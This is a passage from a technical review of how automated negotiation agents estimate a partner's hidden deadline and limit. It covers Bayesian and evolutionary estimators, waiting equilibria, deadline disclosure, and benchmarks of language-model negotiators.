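For each cell, the agent plans its concessions as if that cell were correct. If the partner's deadline comes first and its limit is acceptable to the agent, the agent aims to offer that limit at that deadline. If the agent's own deadline comes first, it aims to meet the partner's price curve one round before then. The agent then averages the areas under its planned price curves, weighted by the cells' probabilities, and uses the exponent whose curve has that average area. If two equally likely cells call for exponents of 1 and 3, it uses 1.67.

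Yu and colleagues tested a learning buyer against sellers that always followed the polynomial tactic, with prices from 0 to 100 dollars and deadlines from 20 to 40 rounds. They ran 100 negotiations for each setting. The buyer's average utility was higher with learning in every setting, and it rose as they increased the number of cells from 16 to 400. They also describe three negotiations in detail:

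| Seller's tactic | Seller's limit | Price without learning | Price with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 11.38 dollars | 49.53 dollars | 38.46 dollars |
| Linear | 17.82 dollars | 48.57 dollars | 22.34 dollars |
| Conceder | 11.38 dollars | 33.38 dollars | 20.58 dollars |

These are large savings, but one of the settings suggests that they don't require accurate estimates. There, the buyer considered only a rectangle of possibilities, with deadlines later than its own and limits of at least half its own. Yu and colleagues say that the seller's true deadline and limit always lay outside this rectangle, but given how the numbers were drawn, that would have been true in only about seven of eight negotiations. The buyer still did better than without learning, though not as well as with a better rectangle.

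One reason is that a buyer that has to leave first doesn't need to know the seller's deadline, only what the seller will ask for just before the buyer's own. Every curve that fits the offers perfectly predicts the same price for that round. In the example above, a customer that must leave after round 18 can expect a price of 166 dollars in round 17, whichever of the first three candidates is correct. Since Yu and colleagues drew both deadlines from the same range, the buyer had to leave first in about half of their negotiations.

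### Several issues at once

Zhang, Ren and Zhang (2014), in *An innovative approach for predicting both negotiation deadline and utility*, extend the Bayesian approach to negotiations over several issues. Their agent estimates the deadline and one reservation utility for the whole package, instead of a reservation price for each issue. They report that the method increased the agent's profit and its success rate.

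The method works only when the two sides want opposite things on every issue and all issues have equal weight. If their scoring functions also match, the own-utility proxy is exact, so the agent can treat the negotiation as if it were over a single price. If the weights differ, the fitted curve will contain the proxy's errors, as AQUAMan's did.

An evolutionary method avoids the proxy by working with the issues themselves. It assumes that the partner's offers on each issue follow a separate polynomial curve and that all the curves end at the same deadline. A candidate solution consists of this shared deadline and a limit for each issue. The agent adds up the errors between each candidate's curves and the partner's offers. An algorithm modelled on the spread of weeds then creates more variants of the candidates with smaller errors and discards those with the largest.

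The published illustration has a buyer that starts at a price of 40 and a duration of 5 and moves both at a constant rate. Its true limits are 70 and 20, and its deadline is 7. The algorithm compares three candidates:

| Deadline | Price limit | Duration limit | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66 | 17 | 0.1587 |
| 7 | 70 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| 8 | 74 | 22 | 0.0161 |

The correct candidate wins, but only because the limits in the other two are whole numbers. A deadline of 8 with a price limit of 74.29 and a duration limit of 22.14 would fit the offers perfectly, and so would a deadline of 14 with limits of 100 and 35. A larger population of candidates makes a perfect fit easier to find, but it doesn't make it possible to tell which perfect fit is correct.

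In 1,000 random negotiations per setting over four equally weighted issues, the evolutionary agent's average utility was very close to that of an agent that knew its partner's limits and deadline. With deadlines of 30 to 40 rounds, for example, it averaged 0.618, against 0.625 for the fully informed agent. It also did better than the 2014 Bayesian method, whose running time rose to 3,000 seconds with seven issues, compared with 3 seconds for the evolutionary search.

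The gap in utility could be this small even if the estimated deadlines were far off. When the evolutionary agent expects to leave first, it aims to meet its partner's curve one round before its own deadline, as Yu and colleagues' buyer does. All the perfect fits predict the same offers up to that point, so the agent can do as well as a fully informed one without knowing when its partner would have left.

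### How the estimators compare

The estimators differ less in what they observe, which is always the partner's past offers, than in what they assume about the partner.

| Estimator | Issues | Assumed behaviour of the partner | What selects the limit or deadline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sycara (limit only) | One in the tests | Asks for 17% more than its limit | The assumed mark-up | Joint utility of 0.22 when both learn; no estimation error |
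| Hou | One | One tactic from a known family | Starting values or search limits | Better deals than with existing tactics |
| Mok | One price curve at a time | Exponential time-dependent tactic | The grid of values it tries | Better individual and joint results |
| Sim and colleagues | One | Gives up a growing share of the remaining distance | A separate estimate of the limit | Utility of 0.7 to 0.8; no estimation error |
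| Yu and colleagues | One | Polynomial tactic | The rectangle and its initial probabilities | Higher utility than without learning; no estimation error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several, equally weighted | Opposed interests and a time-dependent tactic | Initial probabilities | Higher profit and success rate |
| Evolutionary search | Several | Polynomial tactic on each issue, with one deadline | Search limits | Utility of 0.618, against 0.625 with full information; no estimation error |

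When a partner uses the polynomial tactic, none of these methods resolves the ambiguity between its limit and its deadline. An agent could resolve it for a partner that follows the rule assumed in BLGAN, or Mok's exponential tactic with β ≠ 1, but the agent would have to know that the partner follows that rule. Applying BLGAN's formula to a partner with a different rule can give absurd deadlines even when the limit is correct, as it did for the linear provider.

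The tests therefore needed to include partners that break the assumed rule, but rarely did. Zeng and Sycara did include such partners, suppliers that cut their price by 1.5% a round, but the agent facing them did not estimate a deadline. Yu and colleagues varied the exponent between 0.5 and 2 but kept the polynomial form. The evolutionary agent also faced only polynomial partners, and Sim and colleagues' buyer kept one time-dependent strategy throughout each negotiation. These tests cover early and late conceders, but not partners that imitate the agent or change their tactic halfway through.

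Measuring success by utility is a further weakness. Higher utility may come from holding out longer, predicting the next few offers well, or knowing the deadline, and the published averages don't separate these causes. Najjar and colleagues did at least report an error measured in rounds for AQUAMan.

There is little work from 2025 or 2026 on estimating private deadlines. Entrants in the Automated Negotiation League had no reason to attempt it, because the league's deadlines were known.

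## Partners whose offers do not follow a clock

The deadline estimators in the last three sections all fit the partner's offers to a curve over elapsed time. Some partners don't follow such a curve, since they may hold out on purpose, disguise how much time they have, or copy the agent's own concessions. Often a curve will fit their offers anyway, and the agent gets an estimated deadline without any sign that the estimate is meaningless.

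### Waiting for the other side to run out of time

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed two agents that divide a fixed gain. Each has a firm deadline that only it knows, and either can make or accept an offer at any moment. In a sequential equilibrium, each agent's strategy is its best choice at every point, given beliefs that fit what it has seen. The only sequential equilibrium outcome is that both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that has to leave concedes everything.

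The provider again has a limit of 150 dollars and a deadline of round 50, and the customer can pay up to 180 dollars and stay until round 80. The provider asks for 180 dollars and the customer offers 150 in every round until round 50, when the provider accepts 150. If the deadlines were reversed, the price would be 180. Before round 50 there are no concessions to fit a curve to, and a provider with a deadline of round 70 would have made the same offers.

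To see why the agents don't split the difference, suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and one agent proposes an equal split at the start.

1. An agent with a deadline of 70 that refuses and waits will outlast its partner 70% of the time. It therefore expects 70% of the gain, which is better than half. Every agent with a deadline after 50 refuses for the same reason.
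2. A partner that is willing to accept half must then have a deadline before 50. An agent with a deadline of 40 would outlast such a partner 80% of the time, so it refuses too.
3. Now only agents with deadlines before 25 would accept, then only those before 12.5, and so on until nobody is left.

The same argument works for unequal splits. Let the proposal give agent A a share x of the gain and agent B the rest, and let D_A and D_B be the latest deadlines at which each might still accept. A accepts only if its deadline is before x·D_B, and B only if its deadline is before (1 − x)·D_A. Every two steps multiply each cutoff by x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4, so the cutoffs shrink to zero for every split that gives both agents a positive share.

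This shows the idea for one simple distribution of deadlines. Sandholm and Vulkan prove the result for mixed strategies too, in which agents choose at random among their actions. An offer to share suggests that the sender has an early deadline, so the recipient should refuse it. If the recipient accepts, the sender learns that it could have done better by waiting.

They also find that in most cases neither discounting nor risk aversion changes the result. In the example above, if a deal loses half its value by round 100, the cutoffs are 61, 35 and 18 instead of 50, 25 and 12.5, but they still shrink to zero. The exceptions require severe discounting. If a deal keeps only a tenth of its value by round 100, even an agent that is sure to outlast its partner can expect only 39% of the original gain from waiting. It would rather take half at once, so the first step of the argument fails.

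An agent facing such a partner can still rule out deadlines that have passed. A customer with a deadline of round 80 starts with an 80% chance of outlasting the provider, but if the provider is still negotiating in round 60, that chance has dropped to 50%.

*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the proposer knows how much time is left but the responder has lost track. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it prefers until the final period, when it may switch to the one the responder prefers. The responder can infer from the switch that the deadline has arrived, but too late to plan around it. Losing track of time strengthens the responder's position, because it can rationally reject offers that it would otherwise have to accept.

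### What agents do when they know less

The waiting result depends on what the agents know. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings point out in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information* that Sandholm and Vulkan assume both sides know how large the gain is and how likely each possible deadline is. An agent that doesn't know its partner's limit can't safely wait, because it may be holding out for something the partner can't give.

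Suppose the customer opens at 120 dollars and follows a Boulware curve with e = 0.2 towards its limit of 180 in round 80. In round 50 it is still offering only 126 dollars. The provider makes its final offer of 150, but the customer refuses because it prefers the price it would offer next. The provider leaves, although a deal at any price between 150 and 180 would have suited both.

In *Bargaining with incomplete information* (2005), Fatima and colleagues work out what happens under different states of knowledge. Both agents bargain over a single price and must use a time-dependent tactic, but each can choose where its curve starts and ends, when it ends, and how it bends. A patient agent prefers a late agreement and an impatient one an early agreement. When both sides have the same kind of information about each other, the results are as follows:

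| Each side knows the other's | Both patient | One patient | Both impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit nor deadline | Equal split, near the start | Equal split, near the start | Equal split, near the start |
| Deadline | Equal split, at the earlier deadline | Patient agent gets everything, at the earlier deadline | Equal split, near the start |
| Limit | Agent with the later deadline gets everything, at the earlier deadline | Patient agent gets everything, near the start | Equal split, near the start |
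| Deadline and limit | Agent with the later deadline gets everything, at the earlier deadline | Agent with the later deadline gets everything, at the earlier deadline | Agent with the later deadline gets everything, near the start |

Two patient agents reach Sandholm and Vulkan's outcome only if they know each other's limits. If they know each other's deadlines but not the limits, each must be ready to concede to its own limit by the earlier deadline, and they agree near the middle. If they know neither, they concede early because only that ensures a deal. With e = 5 on both sides, the provider and the customer above would agree at about 162 dollars around round 13.

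If a patient buyer knows the seller's deadline and the seller knows nothing about the buyer, the buyer pays the seller's limit, 150 dollars in this example, instead of the midpoint of 165. If the seller is also patient and learns the buyer's deadline, the price returns to 165.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that an impatient agent will take any price within the range acceptable to both if that brings the agreement forward, which Fatima and colleagues justify by assuming a narrow range and a distant deadline. The second is that neither agent holds out when both know nothing. Their equal split depends on this, because a customer that suspected the provider of conceding early could get a lower price by conceding late.

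Their earlier paper deals with partial knowledge. A buyer thinks the seller's deadline is one of two dates, both before its own, and prefers to agree as late as possible. It can offer the seller's limit by the earlier date or hold out until the later one. In one set of simulations, holding out gave the higher expected utility only when the probability of the earlier date was below about 0.3. The further apart the two dates were, the more risk it was worth taking.

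Agents negotiating several issues also have to choose whether to settle them one by one. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* determines equilibria for agents that are uncertain about each other's deadlines and finds that both sides do best by negotiating all the issues as a package.

### Telling the partner when time runs out

The waiting model suggests that an agent with an early deadline should keep it secret. *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining* (Hurkens and Vulkan, 2006) analyses a market where paired traders know each other's deadlines and those with longer deadlines fare better, which suggests the same. But a partner that learns of a deadline may speed up instead of waiting.

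Suppose the provider lowers its offer by one dollar a round, from 200 dollars to its limit of 150, again with a deadline of round 50. The customer starts at 120 dollars and raises its offer in equal steps that would reach its limit of 180 in round 80.

| What the provider does | How the customer responds | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its deadline secret | Continues at the same pace | 154 dollars |
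| Reveals it | Speeds up to reach its limit by round 50 | 164 dollars |
| Reveals it | Holds out for the provider's limit until round 50 | 150 dollars |

If the provider reveals the deadline, it gains about 9 dollars if the customer concedes faster and loses about 4 if the customer holds out, so revealing it pays on average when the chance of a faster pace is above 31%. Keeping the deadline secret is even worse against the Boulware customer from the earlier example, because that customer would let the provider leave without a deal.

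People seem to respond more like the customer that speeds up. The experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied the time pressure on the negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their final deadlines, even if their alternatives were poor, but they mistakenly believed they should keep their deadlines secret.

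Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, attributes the mistake to short-sightedness. People think about the pressure a deadline puts on them and forget that it puts the same pressure on the other side. When the provider's time runs out, the customer loses the deal too, whether or not it knew about the deadline. If the provider keeps the deadline secret, only the provider hurries to reach a deal.

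This applies to final deadlines but not to time costs, which Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business-school summary of this research, treats separately. If the provider loses a dollar for every round its machines stand idle and the customer loses nothing by waiting, revealing this cost would only give the customer a reason to stall.

Later evidence for Moore's explanation is mixed. *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations* reports a study in which the short-sightedness disappeared when participants rated the general influence of a deadline before estimating the price, instead of after. In a second study, where pairs negotiated under a tight deadline, removing the short-sightedness brought their reservation prices closer together but did not change the final prices or how often the talks failed. If a mistaken view of deadlines cost negotiators money, correcting it should have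 changed these results.

Gino and Moore (2008), in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, also argue for disclosure. That paper is listed on the Many Co-Authors website, where Francesca Gino's co-authors document the source of the data in their joint studies and can explain whether they have retracted a paper. Moore wrote the 2004 paper alone, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend only on his work with Gino.

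A software agent should be more careful about revealing its deadline than these results suggest. The results come from human partners, whereas BLGAN and the buyer designed by Yu and colleagues are programmed to exploit a deadline. Both plan to pay the partner's limit at the partner's deadline. An agent could safely reveal its deadline to a partner that follows the clock, but it would have to know what kind of partner it faced.

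### Faking a pace

An agent can also mislead its partner by conceding faster or slower than its deadline calls for. Whether it should seem patient or hurried depends on what the partner does with its estimate. If a customer wants to outwait the provider, the provider has a reason to seem patient. AQUAMan makes better offers to users that seem about to leave, so they have a reason to seem hurried. A user can fake the pattern of an early deadline by asking for a service that is cheaper to run but almost as useful to itself, which the delegate would count as a real concession.

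Seeming patient can backfire. Suppose the provider with a deadline of 50 rounds takes 50 cents off its price each round instead of a dollar. A customer that knows the provider's limit of 150 dollars and assumes the price falls at a constant rate will estimate a deadline of 100 rounds.

If the customer ignores this estimate and keeps to its original schedule, it offers 157.50 dollars in round 50. The provider accepts and gets about three dollars more than it would have at its honest pace. But if the customer believes the false estimate, it expects to leave first, so it plans to meet the provider's price in round 79, just before its own deadline. The provider should be asking for 160.50 dollars by then, so the customer concedes more slowly and offers only 145.60 dollars in round 50, which is below the provider's limit. Even if the provider suddenly drops its price to 150 dollars, the customer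 refuses because its own next offer is better for it, and the provider loses the deal.

### When the partner copies the agent

How fast people concede depends on their opponent as well as on the time left. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that people under high time pressure were more likely to concede and to reach agreement. Time pressure affected their strategy more when the deadline was near and less when the opponent was inflexible. A negotiator who holds firm to see how fast the other side concedes may therefore slow those concessions.

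With a tit-for-tat partner, the effect is much stronger. Suppose both the customer and the provider measure each other's concessions with the own-utility proxy and answer with concessions of the same size. Let p be what the provider gains for each unit of utility the customer gives up, and c what the customer gains for each unit the provider gives up. If the customer sees an improvement of 0.02 in the provider's offer, it gives up 0.02 itself. The provider gains 0.02·p and gives up the same amount, and the customer then sees an improvement of 0.02·p·c. Each improvement the customer sees is therefore

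G = p·c

times the one before. The two sides' errors multiply, which can make the concessions grow, shrink or stay the same.

If both sides concede only on price, the errors cancel. The customer puts a weight of 0.3 on price and 0.7 on delivery, and the provider puts 0.8 and 0.2. When the customer raises its price by 10 dollars, it lowers its own utility by 0.03 and raises the provider's by 0.08. The provider responds by giving up 0.08 of its own utility, taking 10 dollars off its price, and the customer regains 0.03. Each side badly misjudges the other, but G is exactly 1. The same holds for any mix of issues, as long as both sides concede in the same proportions.

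When the proportions differ, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the customer always moves price and delivery by equal shares of their ranges, so that p = 1. The provider also concedes on both issues, but not necessarily equally. The first improvement the customer sees is worth 0.02. After eight exchanges, the customer fits a polynomial curve to its total gains in exchanges 4 and 8. It also knows that the provider's final offer would be worth 0.70 more to it than the first.

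| Provider's cut in delivery time for every 10 dollars off the price | G | Estimated exponent | Estimated deadline, in exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 days | 0.80 | 2.02 | 589 |
| 1 day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35 |
| 1.56 days | 1.25 | 0.56 | 11 |

All three estimates come from the customer's own concessions, which the provider returns with a slightly different mix of issues, so the calculation never uses the provider's actual deadline. The concessions shrink in the first case, which makes the provider look like a Conceder with plenty of time, and grow in the last, which makes it look like a Boulware agent about to leave. Growing concessions may at least lead to a quick deal, but shrinking ones can end in deadlock. If G = 0.80, the customer's total gain cannot exceed 0.10, however long the two sides negotiate.

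Even when the errors cancel, the estimated deadline depends on the size of the customer's first improvement. With G = 1, reducing that improvement from 0.02 to 0.01 would raise the estimate from 35 exchanges to 70. If neither side makes a first concession, both repeat their opening offers forever, and their offers look the same as those of two fully rational agents waiting for each other's deadline.

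The customer can test for imitation by repeating its last offer for a few rounds and checking whether the partner stops conceding too, as Najjar and colleagues' 2021 detector does. The test takes time, and its result is less clear when the partner mixes the two tactics. If a provider lowers its price by four dollars a round, and by three when the customer pauses, its concessions depend mostly on time, but a curve fitted to the four-dollar cuts would still be wrong.

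### Language models at the bargaining table

A negotiator built on a large language model may have no fixed concession rule. It reads the history of the negotiation, chooses an offer and writes a message to accompany it. Developers of such agents have two separate abilities to test: handling a deadline the agent has been told about, and inferring what its partner is hiding.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, concentrate on hidden information. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has a language model bargain over a price with a simulated partner. The rules for ending the negotiation are public, and the partner hides three things:

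- its reservation value;
- its urgency, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

The model has to infer the three hidden quantities from the partner's prices and messages and report its estimates. The partner is a program with known settings, so the benchmark can compare these estimates with the true values. The belief error is the average of the errors on the three quantities.

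The benchmark also addresses the problem of imitation. It has six families of partners, and the model isn't told which one it faces. Some respond mainly to their own hidden limits and urgency, others mainly to what the model has just done. They also differ in how much their messages reveal about their true stance. A model that treats every fast concession as a sign of urgency will do worse against partners that are only reacting to it.

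The benchmark separates the causes of a poor result by giving the model more information. Suppose a model earns an average of 40 dollars using its own inferences, 50 when given the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden type, and 55 when given the actual type. The best strategy the benchmark can compute earns 70. The model then loses 10 dollars through poor inference, 5 because the partner's type is uncertain, and 15 because it makes poor use of the information it has. The first difference can be negative, which means the model did worse with the correct probabilities than with its own inferences.

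Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language-model agents, each in the same 1,800 negotiations, alongside three simple programs that conceded 1%, 10% or 30% at a time. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they captured, how well they used the partner's cues, how accurate their beliefs were, and how reliably they followed the rules. A high rate of agreement is therefore no evidence that a model has judged its partner correctly. A model that reached 95% of possible deals but got only 40% of the gain in each would capture 38% overall.

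Urgency is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a hidden deadline. Even if a model estimates it accurately, that may not be enough to determine when to settle, because a partner that seems calm may be about to leave.

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, tested how agents perform under a known time limit. In their simulated freight market, shippers and carriers bargain over prices on a shared clock of 12 turns, six for each side. If they have no deal by then, the negotiation fails. Nine language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, competed under the same rules as engines based on fixed rules, search, optimisation or machine learning. They lost significantly to the two strongest engines in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model, llama3.3:70b, had the highest raw profit of the twelve participants on the shippers'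 side, but the lead was not statistically significant.

Another model, deepseek-r1:70b, matched with a carrier in only 2.5% of its negotiations because it often exceeded the 90-second limit for each reply on the single-GPU workstation. A low match rate can therefore reflect slow hardware rather than poor bargaining. The models in this tournament were also small enough to run on one machine, and both of the named ones date from around the start of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

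Neither study asked a model to estimate when a partner with a private deadline would leave. A test could use the same kind of simulated partner as TERMS-Bench, hide the number of rounds, and measure the error in the model's estimate. The model might also ask the partner for its deadline, which the agents in the earlier sections couldn't do. The answer would be useful only if the partner had a reason to tell the truth.

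In the freight market, a partner's offers may also not follow a clock because every carrier negotiates with every shipper at the same time. All nine engines track how many of their other negotiations have closed or already have an acceptable offer. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues designed the rule-based, search and optimisation engines to use these alternatives as leverage. A carrier that suddenly stops conceding may have found a better shipper, but the shipper it is holding up can see only its own negotiation. The match rate of one engine, trained only in isolated negotiations, fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce and it had to compete with other carriers for them.
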